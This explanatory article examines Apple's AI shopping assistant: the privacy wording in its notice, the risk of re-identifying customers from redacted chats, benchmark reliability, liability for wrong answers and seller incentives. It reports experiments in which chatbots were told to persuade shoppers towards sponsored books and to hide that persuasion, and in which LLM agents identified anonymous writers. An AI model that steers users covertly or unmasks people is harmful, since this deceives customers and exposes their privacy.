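The word "elements" does not specify how much of a conversation Apple sends. A language model usually does not retain earlier messages, so the software around it has to resend them with each new question for a follow-up such as "what about the bigger one?" to make sense. If the assistant works this way, a detail from the start of a chat could reach the provider several times.

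It is also unclear whether Apple sends facts that the customer never typed, such as which iPad they own. Apple mentions only the transcript in the shopping notice. But it says it shares "deidentified chat, device, and account information" when customers use a small version of its Support Assistant that works without the full app.

Apple has not described how it finds the identifiers. Software that does this usually searches for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address or phone number, and uses a trained model to spot names and places. Names are harder to catch than email addresses because a word like "Rose" could be a customer's name or the colour of a phone.

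### How Apple changed the wording

The original wording appears in MacRumors' report of 22 July. Apple had rewritten the part of the notice about outside companies by 7 August, when a search engine stored a copy. The new text was still there in November.

| | July wording | Wording by 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the chat | "our partners" | "our technical providers" |
| What Apple shares | "the chat" | "elements of the transcript" |
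| Personal identifiers | Apple "scrubs" them before sharing | Apple shares "after removing" them |
| Purpose | To help Apple provide "a conversational response" | To generate "a more natural conversational response" |
| Limit on the recipients | They use the information "only" for that purpose | None in this paragraph |

The most important difference for customers is the missing limit on how partners may use the chats. The rule Apple published in July would have barred a partner from training its own models on them. In the current paragraph, Apple explains why it shares the text but does not say what else the recipient may do with it. Apple has not explained the change, and the contracts may still contain the old limit.

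Apple made the change at least 17 days before anyone reported seeing the assistant, so the new wording applied to the Early Preview from the start. TechRepublic missed the change and reported on 25 August that the current notice restricted Apple's partners to helping with the reply.

A more general clause further down the notice still applies. In it, Apple says it may give information "which cannot be linked to you" to companies that help provide its products and services or help it market to customers. Those companies "are obligated to protect your information", but the clause doesn't explicitly ban them from using chats for their own purposes. The clause is older than the assistant, and Apple used exactly the same words in the version dated 20 September 2021.

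Apple's general privacy policy may give customers stronger protection. In the July 2025 version, Apple says its "service providers" cannot use personal data for their own purposes and must delete or return it when they finish the task. It promises only that "partners" must protect the data. A technical provider sounds more like a service provider than a partner, so the new wording could put the chats under the stricter rule.

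Relying on this has two problems. First, Apple doesn't use the terms consistently. The Apple Support app's notice calls the companies behind the Support Assistant "partners" in one paragraph and "a service provider" in another. Second, the stricter rule covers only personal data, and Apple might argue that a chat without identifiers no longer qualifies. But Apple's own definition includes data that Apple can link to a person. Because Apple keeps the full transcript for the same customer to return to, it could probably make that link even if the provider could not.

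Two of Apple's other privacy notices are much more explicit than the shopping notice, which has no equivalent rules for outside companies. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, which covers the use of OpenAI's chatbot through Siri and other features, names OpenAI and sets rules for requests from people who don't sign in to a ChatGPT account. OpenAI must use those requests only to answer them, must not store them unless the law requires it, and must not train its models on them. Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*, which covers Apple's software for programmers, sets similar limits on OpenAI.

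### What Apple removes from support chats

Apple describes a similar process most fully in its terms for the Support Assistant. According to the March 2026 version, Apple pseudonymises serial numbers, removes unique identifiers and redacts transcripts before sharing information with its partners.

Pseudonymising a serial number means replacing it with a code that doesn't reveal the number to the partner. But if Apple uses the same code every time, the partner can tell that two chats concern the same device, even without knowing whose it is. Apple doesn't say whether it reuses the code.

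Apple makes an exception for names, cities and states that customers type themselves. It leaves these in because it uses them "to create the conversational experience". The terms also allow Apple and its partners to record what the customer types and what the assistant replies.

In the Support app's notice, Apple calls the chats it shares "deidentified" and doesn't mention this exception, so someone who read only that notice would probably assume that a typed name never leaves Apple. The shopping notice is about as brief, so the shopping assistant could have a similar exception. It could also follow a stricter rule, since Apple says in the shopping notice that it removes personal identifiers and lists no exceptions. Apple has not confirmed that any of the support rules apply to shopping.

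### An invented message

Suppose a customer types: "I'm Priya Nolan in Taos, New Mexico. Will order W0123456789 arrive by Friday? It's an iPad for my triplets, who start school on Monday."

| Detail | If Apple removes all the obvious identifiers | If Apple follows the Support Assistant's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Priya Nolan | Removed | Kept |
| Taos, New Mexico | Perhaps removed | Kept |
| W0123456789 | Removed | Probably removed, as a unique identifier |
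| Triplets who start school on Monday | Probably kept | Probably kept, unless Apple redacts it |

Under the support rules, the provider would receive the customer's name and town, so the other details would hardly matter for identifying them. It would learn only that someone has ordered an iPad for triplets about to start school under the stricter approach, and that could describe many American families.

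If Apple removes the name and order number but leaves the town and the mention of triplets, the two remaining details together probably point to one family. Thousands of people live in Taos, and neither detail identifies anyone by itself, so software that checks each word separately for identifiers can miss the combination.

### Experiments on identifying people from their writing

Researchers have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts an early study in which Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. Matching facts to people in this way required organised data or a patient investigator. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income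 from ordinary text.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people by name from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the answers. They had a language model summarise each person's posts and remove names, usernames and other direct identifiers, then gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

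Another of their experiments is closer to a shopping chat, because it used already-redacted conversations with an AI. Anthropic, an AI company, had published interviews in which an AI asked 125 scientists how they used AI tools in their work. The researchers tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them, and the researchers thought 9 of those names were correct, although they could not fully verify the matches.

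The amount of text makes a large difference. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match 9,781 users' posts in the main film forum on Reddit, a discussion site, with their posts in smaller film forums, using only what they had written about films. At a setting where 90% of its guesses were right, the system correctly matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one of the same films in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

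Most shopping chats probably resemble the one-film case, since a person who asks for the price of an iPad Air reveals almost nothing. The Hacker News users had left public comments about their work and interests, and the researchers acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most. The scientists had described research that an agent could look for in published papers. There is no such public record of a shopper's choice of watch strap. Even the mother of triplets would be hard to name unless, for example, a local newspaper had written about the family.

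Some chats reveal more than others, because customers may mention personal details such as a disability or a child's age to get better advice. The risk also grows if a provider can link several chats to the same person, for example through a code that stays the same. Twenty short chats over three years would be more like a forum history than a single question about an iPad would.

Studies differ on how well removing personal details from text protects people. Lermen and colleagues describe work by Xin and colleagues in which commercial tools removed such details from medical records and chatbot conversations, but someone with other information could still infer sensitive facts from what remained. They also cite a study of court decisions by Nyffenegger and colleagues, in which even the best language models performed poorly at identifying people in anonymised documents. The type of text evidently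 matters, and nobody appears to have tested short conversations with a shop.

These experiments all measure how well someone could identify people by trying. Apple's providers may have no interest in identifying customers, and their contracts may forbid it. But a security breach could also expose a provider's stored chats to other people, which is a good reason to leave out names and unusual family details. Priya Nolan could have asked only whether her order would arrive by Friday.

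### Answering an order question without revealing the customer

Questions about existing orders look like the hardest case for privacy because a useful answer depends on one customer's record. The outside company doesn't need to know who the customer is, since Apple could look up the order itself and send only the facts needed for the reply.

For the invented message, the process could work like this:

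1. The customer has signed in, so Apple knows which account the message comes from.
2. Apple's software finds the order number, checks that the order belongs to that account, and replaces the number with a label such as "Order 1".
3. It looks up the delivery date in Apple's records. Suppose the date is Thursday.
4. It sends the provider the question, the label and the date.
5. The provider's model writes a sentence saying that Order 1 should arrive on Thursday, in time for Friday.
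6. Apple puts the real order number back and shows the reply to the customer.

The provider learns that somebody is expecting a delivery on Thursday, but it never needs the customer's name, account or order number. The method is also safer because the model cannot access the order system, so it cannot retrieve another person's order by mistake.

Apple has not said that it supplies the facts for the provider to turn into fluent sentences. Its phrase "a more natural conversational response" would fit that system and an ordinary chatbot equally well.

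Replacing the order number still leaves the customer's mention of triplets in the message. Apple could remove it by replacing the customer's own words with a summary, such as "the customer asks whether Order 1 will arrive by Friday". Apple would then need its own software to understand the message, and the summary might leave out something important, such as the children's ages if the customer had asked which case would survive three five-year-olds. Removing everything personal would therefore make some of the advice worse.

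### Whose model Apple might be using

In July, MacRumors took the mention of partners as a sign that Apple might be using another company's AI model. The later wording makes this more likely, since generating a natural reply is what a language model does. But Apple had not identified the model when the preview began, and no later report appears to have established whose it is.

Google is an obvious candidate because it helps Apple with Siri. In a joint statement on 12 January, Google (2026) and Apple said the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. These models would help power Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for its devices, including a more personalised Siri. The companies did not mention the Apple Store app.

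Apple also runs those models differently from what it describes for shopping. In its introduction to the new models, Apple says they run only on the user's device and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody can keep or read users' requests. It says user data there "is never stored or shared with anyone, including Apple". The most capable model runs on computers in Google's data centres, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software.

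Google mostly helped make the models. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had refined four of them using the outputs of Gemini models, meaning it used Gemini's answers to help train them, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) quotes Federighi, who leads Apple's Siri team, as saying that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers", nor the infrastructure Google uses to deliver them.

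At least some of the shopping assistant's work probably happens outside this system, since Apple tells customers that it shares parts of their chats with outside companies. Apple could be using its own models for some tasks, such as finding identifiers, and an outside model for the wording. It could also be paying for Google's standard Gemini service, as other businesses do, under a separate arrangement from the one for Siri.

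OpenAI is the other company with an established role in Siri, but that arrangement doesn't match the shopping assistant's either. The ChatGPT extension is off until the user enables it, and Siri normally asks before passing on a request. Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that the new Siri app in iOS 27 also starts with Siri and lets the user decide when to switch. People therefore know when OpenAI will receive their words. In the shopping notice, Apple doesn't name a recipient or describe a way to chat without sharing.

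Relations between Apple and OpenAI also worsened during 2026. In May, Bloomberg's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing possible legal action because the partnership had not brought the benefits it expected. In July, Apple sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), Apple said it was not challenging the separate agreement to include ChatGPT in its products. The dispute makes a new deal for the shop less likely, but Apple could have signed one earlier.

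In March, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let ChatGPT's competitors connect to Siri, so that users could choose an assistant for their phone. By mid-June, Apple had not said when it would release the necessary software, according to iClarified (2026). The plan would not determine which company Apple hires for its shopping assistant.

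A technical provider doesn't have to be the company that made the model. It could be a cloud company that hosts other firms' models, or a business that sells ready-made customer service chatbots. Apple's notice refers to "providers" in the plural, so there may be several, and the wording would let Apple replace one without revising the notice.

Customers cannot easily find out where Apple sends their text. If their phones communicate only with Apple's servers, inspecting the traffic will not reveal it. Asking the assistant is unreliable, because language models sometimes misstate who made them. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Explores Selling Its Products Through AI Assistants [Report]*, describes job listings for Apple's online shop that concern sales through AI assistants, but does not identify the company behind this assistant.

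## How accurate and how impartial its advice can be

Apple warns in the Early Preview's small print, which Miller copied from the app, that the assistant "may give answers that contain inaccuracies". Apple does not say how often or on which subjects. TechRepublic called inaccuracy a notable risk for prices, payment terms and trade-in values, which are the subjects of three of the six suggested prompts. Nobody appears to have published a test of the assistant's answers, so the evidence on how far to trust it comes mostly from other companies' chatbots.

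### How a shopping chatbot goes wrong

When a language model lacks a fact, it may invent a plausible one. For example, it could tell a customer that an iPad comes with an Apple Pencil, because some other tablets come with a stylus, and the customer might not discover the error until they opened the box. In August, a MacRumors commenter proposed timing how long the assistant would take to make up a discount code. An invented code would fail at checkout, so the customer would discover that error before buying.

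Out-of-date information, such as an iPhone trade-in credit from before the September cut, is harder to notice because it used to be true.

The assistant can also get every fact right and still misunderstand the customer. Suppose a woman with an iPhone asks which Apple Watch to buy as a present for her father, who has an Android phone. If the assistant checks her registered devices, it will find an iPhone and confirm that the watch is compatible, but the watch won't work with her father's phone. The account data makes this mistake more likely because the assistant can rely on it instead of asking who the watch is for.

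Shops can reduce invented and outdated answers by having the chatbot look up facts in their records. The model then doesn't have to supply prices from memory, and correcting a price in the records changes later answers. In a stricter design, ordinary software does the arithmetic and inserts the result, so the model writes only the surrounding text.

Looking up product information doesn't prevent every error. The search may return the wrong phone's price, or the model may misapply the right rule. The records may be out of date, especially for carrier offers, which Apple does not control. Lookups also do little to prevent misunderstandings about what a customer needs, since the catalogue doesn't record who a watch is for. The assistant can ask, although customers may give up on a chatbot that asks too many questions.

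### How researchers test customer service chatbots

The best-known test is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, released in June 2024. A chatbot talks to another language model, which plays a customer from written instructions. The chatbot has to follow the shop's policies and use software tools to look up or change the shop's records. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such chatbots, the retail part has an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Its 115 tasks include returns, exchanges and changes of address.

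*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a task counts as a success only if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the replies contain all the required information. A chatbot that exchanges the right item but sends it to the wrong address fails the whole task.

τ-bench also measures whether a chatbot can succeed repeatedly, which matters to a shop because many customers ask for the same thing. The measure, written pass^k, is the chance that the chatbot completes a task in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

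pass^k = p^k

If a chatbot succeeds nine times out of ten (p = 0.9), its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts (k = 8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of trials. If a chatbot succeeds in c of n trials of a task, they divide the number of ways to pick k of the c successes by the number of ways to pick k of the n trials, then average the results over the tasks. For example, with six successes in eight trials, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 0.54.

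Chatbots fail at some tasks much more often than others. In the original 2024 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 2% of them eight times in a row. It actually managed about 25%, because it completed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A customer with an ordinary request will therefore probably get a good answer the first time, but one with an awkward request may get a bad answer however often they ask.

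Scores have risen a lot since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for Japanese and reran the English version. On the English retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 81.3% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 88.9%. In Japanese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5%, close to the top result of 85.1%.

These scores probably understate how well the best models handle routine orders. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were faulty. In some, the simulated customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the chatbot could pass only by luck. The researchers also had a language model sort the failures in their Japanese retail test by cause. It attributed only 23 of the 63 failures in tests of GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to the chatbot and 36 to the simulated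 customer.

For weak models, by contrast, the original scores were too high because they left out attempts in which the chatbot repeatedly gave an empty reply or a malformed command. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, originally scored 85.3% on the English retail tasks, but only 50.9% once the researchers counted such attempts as failures.

Answering Apple customers' questions about carrier deals and monthly payments is more like the work in *𝜏³-Bench*, a newer test from Sierra, than like changing an address. The chatbot in that test has to find its way through a bank's 698 internal documents, which cover 21 kinds of product. GPT-5.2, the best model when the test was released, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, so finding the right page was not the main difficulty. GPT-5.2 already has successors, and some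 of the bank's tasks require a series of actions in the right order, which is harder than explaining an offer. But the result is still a good reason to check any answer that combines several conditions.

τ-bench does bring out errors that matter to shoppers, including wrong information and misunderstood requests, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). It works because each task has one correct outcome, such as a cancelled order. "Help me choose a Watch" has no such outcome. A chatbot could score 100% on returns and exchanges and still recommend a diving watch to somebody who wants to count steps.

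### Who pays for a wrong answer

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

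Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

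The Air Canada ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, or even other tribunals in Canada. It is also a poor guide to how far a well-drafted disclaimer could protect a company, because Air Canada referred to its contract terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. Apple's warning about inaccuracies might make it harder for a customer to show that it was reasonable to rely on an answer.

Apple goes much further than a warning in the terms for Support Assistant, its technical support chatbot. It says that customers use the chatbot at their "sole risk" and that Apple is not liable for incorrect or misleading answers. It also tells them to check the answers themselves and not to treat the chatbot as their only source of information. The law in some places may limit how much of this Apple can enforce, which Apple partly acknowledges in the terms.

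Those terms cover only technical support. Apple does not appear to have published terms of use for the shopping assistant, and the passage about it in the Apple Store app's privacy notice doesn't mention accuracy or liability. Apple could not sensibly reuse the support terms as they stand, because they forbid customers to rely on the chatbot for decisions about credit, and a customer who taps "iPhone monthly payments" is asking for help with such a decision.

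Apple's US sales policy, which covers purchases in the app, reserves Apple's right to correct pricing errors and to decline or cancel any order, with a refund if the customer has already paid. If the assistant quotes too low a price, the customer therefore has little chance of making Apple honour it, although they would normally see the real price before paying.

If the assistant recommends the wrong product, the customer can usually return it within 14 days, as long as it is in its original condition. That is good protection against a badly chosen iPad, but a mistake about an iPhone carrier offer could still be expensive, because returning the phone may not cancel the plan, and Apple leaves the customer responsible for the carrier's fees.

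Apple says in the app's privacy notice that it provides information about products it does not make "without recommendation or endorsement". That fits a catalogue page, but it would be an odd description of an assistant that had just suggested another manufacturer's case.

Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the chat. Apple saves the shopping assistant's transcripts, but anyone relying on a quoted figure would be wise to keep their own copy.

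### What the assistant has to disclose in Europe

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, about three weeks before the first sightings of the assistant.

There is no sign yet that the Early Preview has reached the EU. If it does, Apple's current small print, which describes the assistant as "powered by artificial intelligence", would probably satisfy the duty to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. That duty would not require Apple to say how often the assistant is wrong or whether it favours some products over others.

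### Whose interests the assistant serves

MacRumors readers joked about the assistant's impartiality. In a top-rated comment on the site's July story, one imagined asking for a laptop for email and browsing and being told that a $6,000 MacBook Pro made browsing "much snappier". In August, another imagined the assistant approving a MacBook Pro costing more than $10,000 as ideal for watching YouTube.

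Sellers have a reason to recommend more expensive products. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) gives the example of shopping sites that charge sellers a percentage of the price, and so earn more when customers buy a more expensive version. Apple sells its own products rather than collecting a fee on other companies' products, but it presumably also earns more when a customer chooses a larger screen or more storage.

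The assistant could favour more expensive models without stating anything false. It could mention the expensive laptop first, describe it more favourably, or leave out that the cheapest one can handle email. This could happen without Apple intending it. If the assistant takes its facts from Apple's product pages, it will be using text that Apple wrote to sell the products.

Human sales staff are not impartial either, and one example came from Apple's own stores in November 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Store Subscription Sign-Up Controversy Exposed* (2026) described videos in which Louis Rossmann, a repair technician and consumer rights advocate, alleged that some employees had signed customers up for trials of Apple One (Apple's subscription bundle) and other services without their informed consent. The trials renewed automatically.

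MacTechNews' *Ungewollte Abos nach Apple-Store-Besuch* explains how customers could end up with unwanted subscriptions after visiting an Apple Store. A customer scanned a code on the salesperson's iPhone, which let the salesperson see the customer's subscriptions and the free trials still available. After a purchase, the customer could start a trial on the salesperson's phone without another identity check, and the trial later became a paid subscription. The German site blamed this easy sign-up together with a rating system for staff, and reported that Apple had dropped the target for its salespeople. AppleInsider's *Apple Stores ordered to stop signing up unwitting customers to services* (2026) also reported that staff were under pressure and that the practice had ended.

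The episode suggests that customers would not necessarily get neutral advice by avoiding the chatbot. It also shows that a seller's incentives can affect more than the choice of hardware. Customers wary of being sold a bigger MacBook than they need might not notice a nudge towards a subscription, and Apple already lists subscriptions among the things it may recommend in the app.

A salesperson can ignore a sales target they think is unfair, or tell a journalist about it, whereas a chatbot works from the same instructions in every conversation, and customers cannot see them. If the instructions are bad, everyone gets bad advice, although Apple can also correct it for everyone at once.

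Apple's small range is a better reason for reassurance, because a customer can look at every current iPad on one page and check whether the assistant has skipped the cheap one. The same small range made one MacRumors reader doubt that the assistant would be much use. Returns also discourage overselling, because Apple has to take back products that disappoint people within the return period.

But prices can still vary widely within a small product range, as the jokes about laptops illustrate. Apple also has little reason to have the assistant mention a competitor's product or tell customers to keep what they have. For someone who only reads email and browses the web, the best advice may be not to buy a new Mac.

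### Experiments on steering shoppers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how strongly a chatbot can influence what people choose. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

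Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below shows the average share of their guesses that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
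| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, and labels barely reduced it. A statement that the assistant works for Apple might therefore do little to protect customers, even if they read it.

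Salvi and colleagues also offered participants $1 in place of their book. People the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their books fell by only about five percentage points. Perhaps the chatbot had persuaded people to choose books they wanted, or they did not want to admit a mistake for $1.

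The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when a company tells it to sell particular products. There is no evidence that Apple has given its assistant such instructions. The choice in the experiment was also much less important than buying a phone. People spending $1,199 have more reason to read reviews, and many already know which model they want.

Customers can make it harder for an assistant to steer them towards sponsored products by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations in twelve language models, found that a request of about thirty tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) removed the steering in every model. The exception that most concerned the researchers was harmful sponsored products, for which a comparison does not help much.

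A customer could use the same method by asking the assistant for a table of every MacBook under $1,000, with the price, screen size and battery life of each. The table makes it easier to see if a cheap model is missing, and the customer can check the figures on Apple's website. A price limit helps too, although *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* points out that a seller's system may try to work out what the customer wanted before they added the limit. The assistant might then suggest reconsidering it.

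### Whether these chatbots increase sales

The strongest evidence on sales comes from randomised trials, in which a company decides by chance which customers get a new tool. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven such trials on a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales the most, by up to 16.3%. AI-written product descriptions and better handling of search queries added roughly 2% to 3%, while the advertising tools had no detectable effect.

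More people bought something, but the average value of a purchase hardly changed. Returns did not increase, and customers' ratings did not fall. This is some evidence that the chatbot did not push people into more expensive or unsuitable products, which would probably have raised the average purchase value or the number of returns. It does not prove that the advice was impartial, because the researchers could not separate the effect of better information from that of persuasive writing.

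The 16.3% is probably too high a forecast for Apple. Customers in the comparison group had no live help before buying, while Apple's customers can already call or text a Specialist. The platform also connected buyers with hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small businesses, in around 20 languages, and buyers have more questions about an unfamiliar seller's product than about an iPhone. Fang and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced customers, so most of Apple's benefit might come from people buying their first Mac or Apple Watch. Two of the researchers had worked as consultants for the platform and a third was its employee, but the random assignment makes the results more credible than a company's ordinary sales figures.

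Amazon has given much larger numbers for Rufus, its shopping assistant. In October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. He also said that Rufus was on course to add more than $10 billion a year in sales, but did not explain the calculation.

The 60% compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who did not, and these groups may have differed from the start. Someone who asks whether a particular blender can crush ice is probably closer to buying one than someone idly looking at kitchen goods. An invented example with 1,000 shoppers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the assistant has no effect on anyone. Half of the shoppers who arrive ready to buy make a purchase, as do one in ten of those who are just looking:

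| Group | Ready to buy | Just looking | Purchases | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 who use the assistant | 110 | 90 | 55 + 9 = 64 | 32% |
| 800 who do not | 200 | 600 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 20% |

The assistant's users are 60% more likely to buy, but the assistant has not caused any sales, because the whole difference comes from who chose to chat. Rufus may well increase Amazon's sales, but the 60% figure does not measure the size of that effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance puts similar proportions of people who were already likely to buy in each group.

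Apple has published no sales figures for its assistant. If it chose the Early Preview's users at random, it could compare everyone who received the assistant, including those who never opened the chat, with everyone who did not. It could also check whether the first group bought more expensive models or returned more of them, which would be better evidence of the quality of the advice than sales alone.

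## How Apple is preparing to sell through other companies' AI assistants

Apple controls what the shopping assistant in its own app can look up and which products it can recommend. Apple would have much less control over a sale through another company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing products or placing an order. If someone asked an agent for a laptop under $1,000, it could compare a MacBook with laptops from Dell and Lenovo, and Apple might never learn that it had lost a sale.

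On 1 December 2026, the news site Axios reported that Apple was exploring ways to sell its hardware through AI chat interfaces, according to *Apple is purportedly considering selling products through AI chatbots* (Sellers, 2026). Axios based the story on job listings from Apple Store Online, the team that runs Apple's online shop. Copies of the listings on job boards show that the plans were at least several months old by then.

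### What the job listings describe

Two of the listings were on a job board by 9 May. Their posting times there are identical to the second, so the board probably imported them together, and Apple may have published them earlier.

Apple's *Agentic Experience Specialist* job listing is for an analyst in Austin, Texas, who would study how customers use "new conversational on-device experiences", help plan usability tests and make the business case for further investment. "On-device" suggests a feature of Apple's own products, such as the shopping assistant or Siri, but Apple names neither. Of the five listings, this one is the weakest evidence that Apple is preparing to sell through other companies' assistants.

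In a job listing for an *Agentic Experience Intelligence Lead*, Apple says the team is building "commerce infrastructure for a world where AI agents shop on behalf of people". The new employee would follow changes at the major AI platforms, measure how Apple's shop performs inside them and recommend where to expand.

On 3 July, Apple (2026) advertised for an "agentic platform integration" product manager, who would turn "LLM partner frameworks" into specifications for Apple's engineers. LLM stands for large language model, and the frameworks are presumably AI companies' technical rules for letting other businesses connect to their assistants. Apple also wants someone who can cope when partners change their strategy or withdraw features, which suggests it doesn't expect these connections to be stable.

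The fourth listing, for an *Agentic Experience Strategist*, was on a job board by 7 August. The strategist would decide how customers learn about, configure and buy products "across LLM platforms and other agentic surfaces". Apple calls this a "build-from-scratch" role and wants someone who can set up partnerships "where none exist", so it probably had few or no such partnerships at the time. Apple also counts Mandarin as an advantage, which could mean it is considering Chinese AI platforms, or only that the strategist would work with colleagues in China.

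Apple followed with the job listing *Senior Product Manager, Agentic Shopping* (2026) on 10 August. The manager would look for new shopping experiences that fit Apple's privacy values and lead a team to build them. Apple mentions no outside AI platform in the listing and asks for experience with its own operating systems and design guidelines, so the job could be partly or entirely about Apple's own apps.

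The listings for the intelligence lead, the integration manager and the strategist are good evidence that Apple is seriously interested in outside platforms, but they don't show that it has signed a deal with one. The only AI assistants Apple names in any of the five listings are Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and it names them as tools an applicant might already use for research. Apple also doesn't mention a launch date or the virtual shopping assistant.

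Companies also advertise jobs for projects they later abandon. Apple has taken down the listing for the integration manager, according to *苹果被曝准备让AI智能体接入线上商店，用户或可让AI代为购物* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Apple may have filled the job or changed its plans.

Outside companies help write the shopping assistant's replies, but an AI company could do that without selling iPhones through its own chatbot, or sell iPhones there without helping write the replies.

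In Taiwan, 葉 (2026) reported in *蘋果傳打造 AI 銷售管道 未來可透過聊天機器人買硬體* that Apple was putting hardware first and had no current plans to sell subscriptions such as Apple News+ this way. Apple's listings support this only weakly, because they refer to "Apple products" without mentioning subscriptions or ruling them out.

### Helping people choose, or buying for them

News outlets disagreed about how far Apple means to go. Axios described people buying Apple hardware directly through a chat. AppleInsider's *Online Apple Store may use AI agents to personalize recommendations* (2 December 2026) interpreted similar evidence to mean that agents would, at least at first, help people choose rather than automate the purchase.

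Apple plans to support both recommendations and purchases. In its listings for the strategist and the integration manager, it says it wants to help customers "discover, evaluate, and purchase" its products, but it doesn't say which will come first. AppleInsider's guess that recommendations will come before purchases is plausible, because a bad recommendation is easier to correct than a bad order.

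Survey research gives Apple a reason to start with advice. In the survey PYMNTS cited in July, 47% of online shoppers had used AI for their latest purchase. They used it to compare products, research the purchase and find product information. Apple would want an agent to have correct facts about the iPad for all these tasks, even if the customer then bought it in a shop.

The same survey found that 64% of consumers expected to use AI shopping agents within two years. That figure deserves more caution because people are often wrong about what they will do in two years, and respondents may have been imagining a tool that compares prices rather than one that spends their money. The survey's sponsor, Visa Acceptance Solutions, would also benefit if merchants prepared for such purchases.

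### How an agent buys a product

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Buy my sister an Apple Watch for under $300." If the agent could order from Apple, the purchase would go roughly as follows. The total in the third row is invented.

| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product data | The agent gets the current models, prices and stock from the shop | A price is out of date |
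| Comparison | The agent picks Apple's cheapest watch, at $249, because it fits the budget | It picks a size that doesn't fit the sister |
| Basket | The shop prepares an order and adds sales tax, for a total of $270 | The order has the wrong colour or address |
| Approval | The agent shows the user the order and the total, then waits | The user agrees without reading it |
| Payment | The agent gives the shop a way to charge $270 | Someone steals or reuses the payment details |
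| Confirmation | The shop takes the money and returns an order number | The number never arrives, so the agent orders a second watch |

The approval step is the user's main protection, and it works only if the total comes from the shop. An agent that calculated the tax itself could show $265, and the user would discover the difference later. If the price changes after the user agrees, the shop or the agent should stop and ask again.

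Some users may want to approve a purchase in advance, for example by telling the agent to buy the watch if its price falls below $230. Nobody then checks the basket before the agent places the order, so the instruction has to cover all the user's requirements, including the size and the latest acceptable delivery date.

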